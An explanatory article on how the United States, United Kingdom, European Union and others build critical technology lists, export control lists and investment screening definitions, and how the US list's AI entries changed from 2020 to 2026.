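# How governments decide which technologies are critical, and how their lists classify AI

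## What critical technology lists are and what they are used for

A critical technology list is an official document in which a government names the technologies it considers important to national security, economic prosperity or both. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and China keep such lists, and artificial intelligence (AI) appears on all the major ones. Governments use them to steer research money, decide which exports need a licence and choose which company takeovers to examine. Few lists serve all of these purposes, and readers often mistake a list that only identifies technologies of interest for one that imposes legal restrictions.

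### Priority lists, control lists and screening definitions

A priority list names technologies that a government wants to lead in or study. The American example is the critical and emerging technologies (CET) list, which dates from 2020. Its latest version is an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) and covers 14 areas, including AI and autonomy. The White House asks federal agencies to keep "a dedicated focus" on American leadership in those areas when they plan research. Working in one of them does not by itself require a company to get a licence or file a form, or create any other legal duty. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, warned in the previous edition, the *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), that the list should not be treated as a ranking for policy or funding.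 That edition is still a priority list in the wider sense, since it names technologies without direct legal effect.

A control list is a legally binding list of goods, software and technology that nobody may export without a licence, or at all. *Critical Technologies* (2015), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the two main American ones. The State Department's US Munitions List covers weapons and defence services. The Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covers less sensitive military items and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters must be able to tell from the text whether an entry covers their product, so control lists tend to be long and technical, while priority lists run to a few pages.

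Governments also need definitions for investment screening, the review of company purchases and stakes that could harm national security. Regulations under the United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 define the areas of the economy in which buyers must notify the government of certain acquisitions, as a minister explained to Parliament in *Updates to the National Security and Investment Act* (2026). The original regulations had 17 areas. Most notified deals go ahead. In the government's response to its consultation on those regulations (2026), ministers wrote that the vast majority of investment poses no threat.

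The United States instead defines critical technologies by pointing to other legal lists. The *Critical technologies* entry in the Code of Federal Regulations sets the definition for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investment. It includes the Munitions List, much of the Commerce Control List, certain nuclear equipment, a set of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the "emerging and foundational technologies" that the Commerce Department controls under a 2018 law. It does not include the CET list, despite that list's similar title.

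One country can therefore call a technology critical in one document and leave it out of another. In 2023 the British government named five critical technologies: AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical technologies*, a history of British technology priorities since 2013, notes that robotics and advanced materials had dropped out. Both were still among the 17 screening areas, so a foreign buyer could have to notify the government of the purchase of a robotics firm even though robotics was no longer one of its critical technologies for science policy. In the United States, pathogens and toxins are "critical technologies" for a takeover review, but the CET list has no area for them. The CET list does name foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots, while the CFIUS definition does not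 mention AI, and an AI product counts there only if one of the other legal lists covers it.

### What "critical" means

These mismatches arise partly because the people who write the lists are asking different questions. Officials who draw up priority lists mostly want to know which technologies would be useful to have. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that British choices throughout the decade rested on historical research strength, comparative advantage and commercial viability. None of these criteria concerns what a rival might do with the technology.

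Export controls are meant to cover technologies that would be dangerous for an adversary to acquire. The *Export Administration Act of 1979* set out the classic test for identifying them. A technology was militarily critical only if the countries targeted by the controls did not already possess it and its export "would permit a significant advance in a military system" of one of them. Even a very valuable technology therefore failed the test if those countries already had it. The Act also generally barred the President from controlling goods that buyers could freely get elsewhere in comparable quality and significant quantity, unless the lack of controls would harm security or foreign policy.

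A third concern is dependence. The Royal Academy of Engineering defines "strategic capabilities" as those a nation wants to have because relying on non-allied suppliers would carry unacceptable risk. Dependence seems to best explain much of the British screening list, which included energy, transport and suppliers to the emergency services, none of them chosen for novelty. An ordinary component that every industrial country can make may hold little interest for scientists, and blocking its export achieves nothing. But it is still risky to depend on if one hostile state makes nearly all of the world's supply.

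The kinds of list correspond only roughly to the meanings of "critical". CFIUS borrows from control lists, so it mostly applies the dangerous-to-lose test. The 2026 White House strategy combines all three meanings, discussing battlefield advantage and theft and warning about overreliance on vulnerable supply chains.

What people consider critical also depends on the role in which they answer. Popper (1998), in *Critical Technologies*, summarised a study by the research organisation RAND based on interviews with managers at 39 American firms. Energy, environmental and living-systems technologies featured far more when the managers answered as technically literate citizens than when they answered for their companies. *A Framework for Identifying Critical Technologies* (2024), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, finds the same ambiguity across today's national lists,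 which offer little clarity on what makes a technology critical or what a government should do about it.

### How the lists developed

The 1979 Act made the Secretary of Defense mainly responsible for a list of militarily critical technologies, specific enough to guide any official deciding on an export licence. Congress wanted a first version by October 1980 and meant it to become part of the export control list. The Militarily Critical Technologies List appeared in 1980 but never worked as intended. According to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), it served as a technical reference and set out the Defense Department's recommendations for what to control. By then it had more than 500 datasheets in 20 sections. Export officials told GAO that the list was outdated and too broad, and the Defense Department's own reviewers of export licences and foreign takeovers preferred to call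 experts they knew. In 2011 the department cut the programme's funding from $4 million to about $1.5 million and stopped updating the content. Staff who protected weapons from tampering or tracked industrial espionage had come to rely on the list more than did the licensing officials for whom Congress had created it.

In the meantime a different kind of list had come into fashion. By 1991 the federal government had three, which GAO's *Foreign Technology* (1992) compares:

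| Compiler | Year | Technologies | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 1990 | 12 | Potential for new products and higher industrial productivity |
| National Critical Technologies Panel | 1991 | 22 | Long-term security and economic prosperity |
| Defense Department | 1991 | 21 | Superiority of American weapons |

These were priority lists, and they consistently reflected concern about foreign competitors. The National Academies' *Mathematical Sciences, Technology, and Economic Competitiveness* (1991) reports that the Commerce Department judged the United States to be losing ground to Japan in 10 of the 12 technologies on its list. But officials told GAO that they had assessed foreign technology informally and without a structured method, relying largely on briefings, in-house experts and conversations.

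Early US lists of critical technologies already included AI. The Commerce Department listed it by name, and the Department of Defense's *Critical Technologies Plan* (1991) had an entry for "Machine Intelligence & Robotics", which it defined as building aspects of human intelligence into computing devices so that machines could function intelligently. Unlike most later priority lists, the plan included a budget, with about $148 million planned for this entry in fiscal year 1992.

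The panel's reports were due every two years and could name no more than 30 technologies. The White House's *Technology Selection and Analysis* (1995) shows that, by the third report, a technology needed to meet only one of a long list of economic and military criteria. For the fourth, the government commissioned the RAND interviews and did not update the list. The panel's legal mandate ended on 31 December 2000, according to the U.S. Code. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), an American research network, later concluded that such reports often did little more than reflect the interests of those consulted and had limited influence on policy.

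Congress legislated again in August 2018, passing two laws in one package. The Export Control Reform Act replaced the 1979 export control framework, which had lapsed in 2001 and which presidents had kept in force by executive order. It also provided for controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act strengthened CFIUS. From November 2018, a Treasury Department pilot programme required foreign investors in certain businesses that made or developed critical technologies to declare their deals. Parties to some deals must file with CFIUS if sending the target company's technology to the foreign investor would require an export licence or similar authorisation, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*. A new entry on an export control list can therefore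 widen investment review without any change to the investment rules.

National priority lists multiplied after 2020. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, surveyed 78 lists from governments and other bodies in 2022 and has since found 112 new or updated ones, according to its *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*. The lists divide technology into very different numbers of areas. Falck and Falk (2024) counted 7 in China's, 10 in the EU's, 12 each in Germany's and South Korea's, 19 in the American one and 20 in Japan's. The University of Marburg's *A comparative overview of critical technology lists* (2026) describes how universities and funders consult some of the new lists when judging the risks of foreign research partnerships, a use that earlier lists mostly lacked.

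### The AI terms on the lists

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which engineers set up a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a program until its outputs fit a large body of examples, instead of writing the program's rules by hand. Nearly all the AI that now concerns governments works this way, so a list entry for machine learning covers most of the field.

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text, are the most familiar kind. EU law uses the near-equivalent term "general-purpose AI model".

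Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make a model work. A large model has many billions of them, but they fit in ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, which the developer cannot later take back.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they reach. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running for 100 days at half that speed, would perform about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Several laws use training compute as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model's abilities. It is an imperfect measure of ability, since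 better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

### Why AI is awkward to list

AI is hard to list because it is a general-purpose technology, and lists work best for technologies with clear boundaries. In *Technology strata*, a University of Cambridge policy briefing, Döme, O'Sullivan and Rodriguez Rivero (2023) argue that government lists name whole families of technology and so lump together the underlying science, core techniques, production tools and finished products, each of which needs different support. They give AI as an example of a term used this loosely. On the 2026 CET list, AI has its own area and also appears under manufacturing, computing, cybersecurity and semiconductors.

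Most of AI is also software. The 1979 Act focused on manufacturing know-how, key production equipment and goods that came with expert instruction, and the datasheets that followed gave the technical values at which an item became militarily critical. Officials can inspect physical goods at a border, but model weights can be sent abroad as a file. Once a developer has published the weights, officials no longer need to ask whether a rival already has the technology, because the rival can download it.

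Private companies now do most of the leading work on AI. In 1991 the Defense Department could plan spending for the AI entry on its list as part of its own research programme. The 2026 White House strategy acknowledges that the private sector "contributes critical capabilities that the government does not possess" and asks agencies to complement private investment instead of competing with it. One of the 1995 criteria was that industry would not invest enough in a technology without federal support. Commercial AI development would have trouble meeting this criterion today, though some AI research might still meet it.

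Finally, the field's vocabulary dates quickly. The National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee was supposed to update the CET subfields at least every two years, but two and a half years passed between the February 2024 and August 2026 editions. Companies replaced their leading models several times during that period. In the 2026 edition, the White House removed the separate entries for deep learning and reinforcement learning and added continual learning and the authentication of autonomous agents. These changes cause few problems for a priority list, because its subfields are only examples. But an export control entry based on last year's technique may not cover this year's, and updating it requires changing the text of the law.

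## How governments choose the technologies on their lists

US government agencies negotiated their list among themselves. The British government scored more than 50 candidate technologies with help from outside experts, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, applied three criteria in an internal analysis. Japan relies on expert panels, and China chooses its technologies as part of its five-year planning.

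### Agency consensus in the United States

In 2020 the National Science and Technology Council set up a subcommittee to identify critical and emerging technologies. By 2024 its members came from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices, including the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior as well as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. Officials from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council, both part of the White House, co-chaired it.

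According to the National Science and Technology Council, experts from the agencies proposed subfields that "their home organizations determined may be critical to U.S. national security". OSTP then organised discussions until the group agreed. ExecutiveGov's *White House Unveils Updated Critical and Emerging Tech List* reported that officials had followed much the same process in 2022. In 2024 the group was revising the 2022 list, and Ambrose (2024) of the American Institute of Physics noted that most of the technologies had not changed.

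The standard for entry was loose. A technology had to be "potentially significant" to national security, which the subcommittee took to include prosperity and democratic values as well as physical safety. The subcommittee left out supporting capabilities such as a trained workforce, preferred technologies that were still developing, and published no scores or record of rejected proposals. An agency therefore only had to believe that a field might matter, and other agencies had little reason to object, because an extra subfield took no money from them.

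The White House has published less about how officials made the August 2026 list. The list is an appendix to a strategy that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires the director of OSTP to submit to Congress after each new National Security Strategy. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, pointed out that the strategy was the first White House document with its title since 1995. Unlike the 2024 edition, the list does not name the participating agencies or describe a consensus, though agencies may well have negotiated over it without a public account. It also does not repeat the promise of an update every two years, so the next revision may have to wait for the next National Security Strategy.

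The White House now defines the listed technologies as those that "are or may become critically important" to national security, and says this is narrower than a list of every relevant or even important technology. The number of areas fell from 18 to 14. A second appendix to the document matches each area to needs such as undersea warfare, missile defence and border security. Several of the matches for quantum technologies are in parentheses because officials expect those uses to emerge only later. The table shows what each area is for, but not why officials chose it over areas they left out. AI had an advantage from the start because the 2025 National Security Strategy had already named AI and autonomy as one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, alongside undersea and space technology.

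The Pentagon keeps a separate list, and a single official can choose what goes on it. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, cut it from 14 technologies to six, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*. His predecessor, Heidi Shyu, had expanded it to 14 in 2022, from 11 under Michael Griffin.

### Expert scoring in the United Kingdom

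In the UK government's *UK Science and Technology Framework* (2023), officials reported that they had assessed more than 50 technologies against eight criteria. Four of these were policy goals:

- sustainable environment
- health and life sciences
- digital economy
- national security and defence

The other four applied across all the goals:

- international comparison
- whether the technology is foundational
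- market potential
- threats and resilience

The government then chose its five critical technologies. It described the choice as "informed by" the assessment, which left room for judgement. The framework contains no weights or scores and does not name the rejected technologies. A committee of ministers, also called the National Science and Technology Council, was to review the list every year, with "a high bar to major change" because research programmes need long-term planning.

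Part of the evidence came from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see the group's results and then reconsider their answers. Officials ran it in autumn 2022, according to *Technology-agnostic system capabilities*, a study of the exercise by the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing. The Government Office for Science's *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024) describes how the office recruited 60 experts from government, business and academia and divided them into four panels of about 15, one for each policy goal.

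The office put a middle step between goals and technologies, which it called "technical capabilities". It did this because it is hard to say directly how much a technology such as photonics contributes to a goal such as a healthy population. One capability was delivering effective health services in people's homes whatever their income. Each panel listed the capabilities that its goal required. The project team merged and reworded the suggestions into 10 to 20 per goal, and the experts checked the result. The experts then scored each capability from 1 (not directly relevant) to 5 (essential), and the team calculated the average and spread of the scores. In four workshops, one for each goal, the experts discussed and rescored the ten capabilities whose scores varied most. The final list had 68 capabilities.

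Participants could know who else was taking part but not how anyone had answered, so that senior people would not sway the rest. The workshop discussions presumably weakened this protection. The panels were also small. If one member of a panel of 15 changed a score from 1 to 5, the average would rise by about 0.27 points, which could easily change a capability's rank when scores were close. The survey ranked capabilities, but the government needed a list of technologies, so officials still had to judge which technologies each capability depended on. The panels' goals covered only half of the eight criteria, and evidence on market potential and international comparison had to come from elsewhere.

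The UK's new Labour government did not keep its predecessor's procedure. Its *Science and Technology Framework* (2025) kept the same five technologies, renaming future telecommunications "advanced connectivity technologies", but gave no criteria or review cycle. Derby (2025), in *What has changed in the new Science and Technology Framework?*, wrote that the new version contained fewer commitments and appeared "with no fanfare".

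Two months later, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* set out six "frontier technologies": the same five plus cyber security. Ministers wanted technologies with the most growth potential that also supported security. They left out technologies for manufacturing, clean energy, defence and the life sciences because other sector plans covered them, so a technology's absence from the six may not mean that ministers thought it less important.

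### Three criteria in the European Union

The European Commission published its list on 3 October 2023 as a recommendation to the EU's member states, using three criteria it had announced that June in its economic security strategy. The first was whether a technology was enabling and transformative, meaning that it could greatly improve performance or radically change whole sectors. The second was the risk of civil and military fusion, in which civilian advances also strengthen armed forces. The third was the risk that someone could use the technology to violate human rights. The British criteria have no equivalent to the third, and the American definition of 2026 does not mention human rights.

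Commission staff did the first analysis and identified ten technology areas. They judged four of them most likely to present sensitive and immediate risks: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. The Commission asked member states to assess the risks of these four with it by the end of 2023, and left the timetable for the other six to later discussions. The British government consulted experts before it chose, whereas the Commission published its selection before inviting others to examine it. This order made sense for a list whose stated purpose was to decide what to study. But AI was already near the top when the member states began their assessments, and the Commission had not published scores that would let them check why.

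### How grouping and weighting change the result

The result of scoring depends heavily on how officials define the candidates and weight the criteria, so the choice is less objective than it looks. Suppose a panel scores six candidates from 1 to 10 on economic potential and security importance, and the list has room for five. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Economic potential | Security importance | Equal weights | 75% economic | 75% security |
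|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 7 | 9 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| AI | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 7.25 |
| Quantum technologies | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Engineering biology | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 5.75 |
| Telecommunications | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Hypersonic missiles | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

With equal weights on security and economic potential, hypersonic missiles are not on the list. If security counts for 75%, they replace telecommunications. AI ranks first when economic potential dominates and third when security does. Quantum technologies and engineering biology also swap places. If *w* is the weight on economic potential, quantum technologies score 9 − 4*w* and engineering biology scores 5 + 3*w*, so engineering biology ranks higher once *w* exceeds 4/7, or about 57% of the total.

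Now suppose the panel enters AI as six subfields. Their average scores are still 8 and 7, so the panel's view of AI as a whole has not changed.

| AI subfield | Economic potential | Security importance | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Perception | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Robotics | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Planning | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Adversarial robustness | 7 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

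With equal weights, the five places now go to foundation models, perception, robotics, semiconductors and planning. Quantum technologies, engineering biology and telecommunications drop out. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a system fail) also drop out, though a single AI entry would have covered both. Splitting a strong field into several entries therefore helps its strongest parts at the expense of its weaker parts and other technologies.

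In 2021, the UK's Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy ranked technologies for an innovation strategy. Its *Methodology to Identify Emerging Technologies with UK Commercialisation Potential* (2021) describes how consultants produced a longlist of 300 technologies, which officials merged into 37 broader ones because these were more useful for policy. AI and machine learning became one item. Officials first ranked the 37 by research strength, giving equal weight to public funding, private funding, research publications and patents. Technologies from medicine and the life sciences took the top six places, and AI came eighth.

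They then ranked the top 25 by number of companies and by investment. AI came first, and cyber security rose from 21st to second. Omics, the large-scale study of genes and other biological molecules, had led the research ranking but missed the commercial top ten. BEIS tried other weights within each ranking and found the results stable, so the order changed because the two rankings measured different things. BEIS also warned that its data on share purchases by investors probably favoured digital companies, which often raise money that way. Of the five technologies the government called critical in 2023, only AI had been in this commercial top ten.

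### Rankings of research output

The British criterion of "international comparison" requires evidence about other countries, but the government did not say what evidence it used. One of the most prominent public sources is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. ASPI counts each country's papers from a five-year period that are among the 10% most cited. In the first edition, ASPI (2023) found China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article in the institute's magazine, The Strategist, reports that China leads in 69 of 74 technologies in the 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025. One of China's three latest gains was natural language processing, the field of AI concerned with text and speech, where the United States had held a narrow lead.

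The tracker also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The rating is high if the leading country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field. China now has a high rating in 41 technologies, up from 33 a year earlier. Four of them are in ASPI's AI category, including machine learning.

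ASPI says that its figures measure the intensity of a country's research, not its current technological level, and that it regards them as a sign of future strength. As a forecast for AI, the method has serious gaps. The companies that develop the leading models do not publish everything they learn, and a model's abilities also depend on computing power, data and engineering skill, which citation counts do not measure. Researchers also tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which favours countries with many scientists.

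Iran's high research ranks have not always been matched by military strength. From 2011 to 2015 it ranked fourth for highly cited research on drones and robot swarms, and it has since become a major producer of military drones. It has also ranked third for a decade in research on air-independent propulsion, which lets submarines stay submerged for weeks, but few people would consider it the world's third-strongest submarine power. The tracker is better evidence of where a country is investing its scientific effort than of its military strength, and officials could reasonably use it to decide which fields to examine more closely.

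### The missing test of criticality

People who study these lists have long complained that nobody has defined what makes a technology critical. In November 1989 Congress described critical technologies as those the country must develop for its long-term security or prosperity, but the law gave no way to identify them. In the RAND paper *What is a Critical Technology?*, Bimber and Popper (1994) set out to give the concept a more meaningful interpretation. A useful test would have to rule some technologies out, and two panels that applied it separately to the same candidates should produce similar lists.

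Three decades later, NNCTA's *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* reached much the same conclusion. The United States still had no operational definition of criticality, meaning one that could guide investment and policy. Committees usually write the lists by consensus, and they find it hard to measure how much a technology matters to different national goals or to balance the interests of the agencies involved. NNCTA proposed judging criticality separately for national security, economic well-being and social well-being. A technology would be critical to security if it could make a large contribution to weapons, or improve intelligence and communication. This test is clearer than the 1989 law, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a large contribution. The White House's 2026 definition has the same problem to a greater degree, since it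 calls technologies critical if they are or may become "critically important".

Forecasting would be difficult even with a better definition. The network gives the example of solar power, which was already cheaper in 2019 than experts had expected it to be in 2030. It may also take 10 to 30 years to find out whether a policy on a critical technology worked, and by then the officials who chose the technology will have moved on.

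Defenders of the lists reply that their main value is getting people to coordinate. Popper, who had co-written the 1994 paper, saw the American reviews of the 1990s largely as a way for government and industry to talk to each other, though one that the government had never managed to sustain. The RAND interviews for the fourth review, reported by Popper, Wagner and Larson in *New Forces at Work* (1998), produced the same broad categories of critical technology as in 1991, according to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit organisation. The researchers also recommended a more regular exchange between government and industry. In 2024 Stephen Welby, an OSTP official, gave a similar reason for the new list, telling ExecutiveGov that it would help in work with allies.

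The coordination argument is a good defence of a list used as a common vocabulary, because agencies that agree on what to call a field can compare their programmes even if the field turns out to matter less than they thought. The argument is much weaker once officials use the list to restrict research partnerships or investment, because a company or university then needs to know why its work is on the list and what would take it off. It also depends on who takes part. The RAND interviews included people from industry, while the 2024 subcommittee consisted entirely of federal officials.

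### Interests and unpublished reasons

Official accounts of these procedures do not mention companies lobbying for particular entries, but they would be unlikely to even if it happened. Agency interests are easier to see. In 2024, the sensors area of the subcommittee's list had separate subfields for transportation, security, health, energy, manufacturing, buildings and the environment, which look like the responsibilities of the departments represented on the subcommittee. All seven were gone by 2026. This does not prove that departments bargained for them, since sensors have different uses in each sector, but a committee that added one item for each member would produce a similar list.

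Choices that look like the result of lobbying may have other explanations. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* pointed out that the 2026 list included cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI. Digital assets were already on the 2024 list, so their inclusion in 2026 was not a new favour to the industry. The omission of open-weight AI is harder to interpret, because the White House gave no reasons for any of its subfields. Officials may have rejected it, thought that "foundation models" already covered it, or never discussed it.

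Changes of government have had a clearer effect. The 2024 list had a clean energy area with ten subfields, including batteries, renewable generation and carbon management. Under the Trump administration this became "nuclear energy", with four subfields. In Britain, the Royal Academy of Engineering found that new governments over the past decade often chose new priorities. David Willetts, the minister behind a 2012 list of eight technologies, says in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Identifying the technologies that will be key* that he distilled the results of two official horizon-scanning exercises into a simple list.

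## How the United States has divided AI on its lists since 2020

The White House has issued four editions of the CET list. The list has become shorter each time, while the AI entry has become longer.

| Edition | Areas on the list | Name of the AI area | AI subfields | Robotics and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 20 | Artificial Intelligence | None | Separate area |
| February 2022 | 19 | Artificial Intelligence | 7 | Separate area |
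| February 2024 | 18 | Artificial Intelligence | 10 | Separate area |
| August 2026 | 14 | Artificial intelligence and autonomy | 12 | Part of the AI area |

Press reports disagree about how many areas the 2026 list has. The Next Web counted 15, but the appendix has 14 headings, and the table in the second appendix has the same 14 rows. The main text of the strategy has a shorter list of 12 "key enabling technologies", which omits biotechnology and quantum technologies. The 2022 list has 19 areas, but one of them, "Networked Sensors and Sensing", has no subfields, and another area already covers networked sensing. The entry looks like a drafting mistake, and without it the 2022 list would have 18 areas, the same number as in 2024.

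### The first three editions

The list began as an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). It gave only the names, in alphabetical order, of 20 areas that federal agencies had identified as priorities for their missions. One was "Artificial Intelligence", which the annex did not define or divide into parts. The annex listed "Autonomous Systems" and "Data Science and Storage" as separate areas, although both overlap with AI.

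Under the strategy, the United States would lead in the highest-priority areas, work as a peer with its allies in other high-priority areas, and manage risks in the rest. But the White House did not assign any of the 20 areas to these three groups. For example, it mentioned AI as a dual-use technology on which Russia was concentrating, but did not say whether the United States intended to lead in it. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that many of the priorities were too broad to guide policymakers and that the strategy had no rubric for deciding which technologies were "high priority". Officials were supposed to update the list every year, but the next edition came out 16 months later.

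The 2022 edition introduced subfields. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that it had focused, where possible, on core technologies instead of their applications. Three of the seven AI subfields were therefore general methods: machine learning, deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks of simple computing units) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Another was "next-generation AI", which the list did not explain. The rest of the list moved closer to military needs. C4ISRNET (2022), a defence news site, reported that the five new areas included hypersonics and directed energy, and that the update closely reflected a list the Pentagon had adopted a week earlier. Agriculture and medicine were no longer separate areas.

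By 2024 AI companies had made chatbots a mass-market product, and the list changed accordingly, replacing the vague "next-generation AI" with foundation models, generative AI, and synthetic data, which is artificially produced data for training and testing models. The ten subfields overlapped heavily. A chatbot, for example, is a generative AI system built on a foundation model. Its developers train it with deep learning, a kind of machine learning, and usually refine it with reinforcement learning, so it belonged under at least five of the ten headings. The overlap did little harm because the list had no legal effect, but it made the entry a poor guide to how the field was organised.

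### How the AI subfields changed

The table below gives the subfields in the documents' own words, with related entries in the same row. The 2020 edition had none.

| 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Machine learning | Distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Deep learning | Deep learning | |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | |
| Sensory perception and recognition | Sensory perception and recognition | Perception, recognition, and sensor fusion |
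| Planning, reasoning, and decision making | Planning, reasoning, and decision making | Planning, reasoning, and decision-making |
| | Foundation models | Foundation models, including large language, multimodal, and world systems |
| | Generative AI systems, multimodal and large language models | |
| Next-generation AI | | Techniques to enable next-generation AI systems, such as continual learning |
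| | Synthetic data approaches for training, tuning, and testing | |
| Safe and/or secure AI | Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use | Adversarial robustness and AI security |
| | AI assurance and assessment techniques | |
| | | Interpretability and control |
| | | Robotics and embodied intelligence |
| | | Autonomous command and control |
| | | Autonomous systems for surface, air, maritime, space, and cyber domains |
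| | | Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence |
| | | Autonomous agent identification and authentication |

The biggest change in 2026 was the merger of AI with robotics and autonomous systems. In 2024 robotics and autonomous systems had their own area with six subfields, four of which were defined by where uncrewed vehicles operate: the surface, the air, the sea and space. The White House combined these four into one AI subfield and added cyberspace. It also moved "autonomous command and control" into the AI area unchanged and dropped the digital infrastructure, such as high-definition maps, that helps vehicles navigate.

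The AI entry grew from ten subfields in 2024 to 12 in 2026 only because it absorbed robotics. Three of the 12 continue the old robotics area, which leaves nine for everything the AI area covered in 2024. Together, AI and robotics went from 16 subfields to 12. The whole list also shrank, from about 120 subfields to 87, so their combined share stayed at roughly 13 or 14%.

The White House did not explain the merger. One plausible reason is that drones and robots increasingly depend on the same machine-learning methods as other AI systems, and another is that the strategy treats "AI and autonomy" as a single military priority. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* observed that the strategy defines this priority less clearly than the other two, undersea and space technology. Pentagon officials had previously used "AI and autonomy" for everything from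 planning software to drone swarms. Because of the merger, a university group studying language models and a company building naval drones now work in the same critical technology area.

Second, the 2026 list drops deep learning and reinforcement learning, and it mentions machine learning only in the entry for "distributed and privacy-preserving" versions, which let developers train a model across many computers or without gathering everyone's data in one place. Machine learning covers so much of the field that naming it no longer distinguishes one part from another, so the change does not suggest that officials consider these methods less important. Most of the 2026 subfields instead describe a kind of system or something a system can do. A chatbot now fits most naturally under foundation models, but a small program that detects bank fraud, which plainly counted as machine learning in 2024,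 has no obvious place on the list.

The new subfields reflect the rise of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. "Multi-agent systems" are groups of agents that work together or compete. "Swarm intelligence" is coordinated behaviour that emerges from many units without a central controller, as in a drone swarm. Another entry covers identifying and authenticating agents, so that the owner of a database, for example, can tell which agent is requesting access and who authorised it.

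Two other additions concern what future models might do. A "world" system is presumably what researchers usually call a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, for example after a robot pushes a box. Continual learning would let a model keep learning after its initial training without losing earlier skills. It is the only example given of "next-generation AI", a label that officials used in 2022 and dropped in 2024.

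The entries on safety became more technical in 2026, as general phrases about trust and responsible use gave way to interpretability, control and robustness.

### AI entries in other areas

The list places some AI-related technologies outside its AI area. Specialised chips for AI have been a subfield of semiconductors since 2022, supercomputing for AI applications is under "future computing technologies", and the manufacturing area includes the use of AI to design materials.

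An AI agent that finds and exploits software flaws would fit in two areas of the list. The information management and cybersecurity area includes "AI-enabled and autonomous cyber capabilities" as a subfield, and the AI area covers autonomous systems for the "cyber" domain. The distinction may be useful because agencies responsible for network defence tend to be different from those that buy autonomous vehicles, but the White House has not explained how to apply it.

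The computing area also lost two subfields from the 2024 list that matter a great deal to AI: cloud services, and data storage and data centres. Companies train their largest models in data centres. The area's new name may explain the change, since "Advanced Computing" became "future computing technologies" and data centres are already a mature industry. The White House also listed computing among the areas where agencies might leave more of the later-stage development to private companies.

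The government remained interested in data centres after dropping them from the list. The Next Web reported in August that the Pentagon was seeking $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, a request Congress had not yet approved. The list also kept edge computing, which runs on local devices, but narrowed it to "tactical environments". Military units cannot always rely on a connection to a distant data centre. However, Jake Steckler of GovAI, a research organisation, found that the best object-detection models performed roughly 30% worse on local devices than in the laboratory, according to The Next Web.

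Removing data centres from the list did not change any export rule or the CFIUS definition of a critical technology, though officials may consult the list when they decide what to control. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* was therefore only partly right to argue that deletions have serious consequences because agencies use the list when they write export controls and screen foreign investment. Deletions matter more for research, where agencies have more discretion.

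### What the White House asks agencies to do

The 2022 and 2024 editions contained almost identical warnings against using the list to set priorities for policy or funding. The National Science and Technology Council called the list a "resource" that agencies "may consult", for example when planning research or protecting sensitive technology from theft.

The 2026 wording is much stronger. Agencies "should include" a dedicated focus on American leadership in the listed areas, and within national security research they should give priority to applying those technologies to security goals. They should also plan that research consistently with the whole strategy. This is still guidance, and the White House set no deadline or penalty. It also acknowledged that the strategy depends on Congress for money and legislation. But officials who ignore the list would now have to explain why, whereas ignoring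 the 2024 list was consistent with its instructions.

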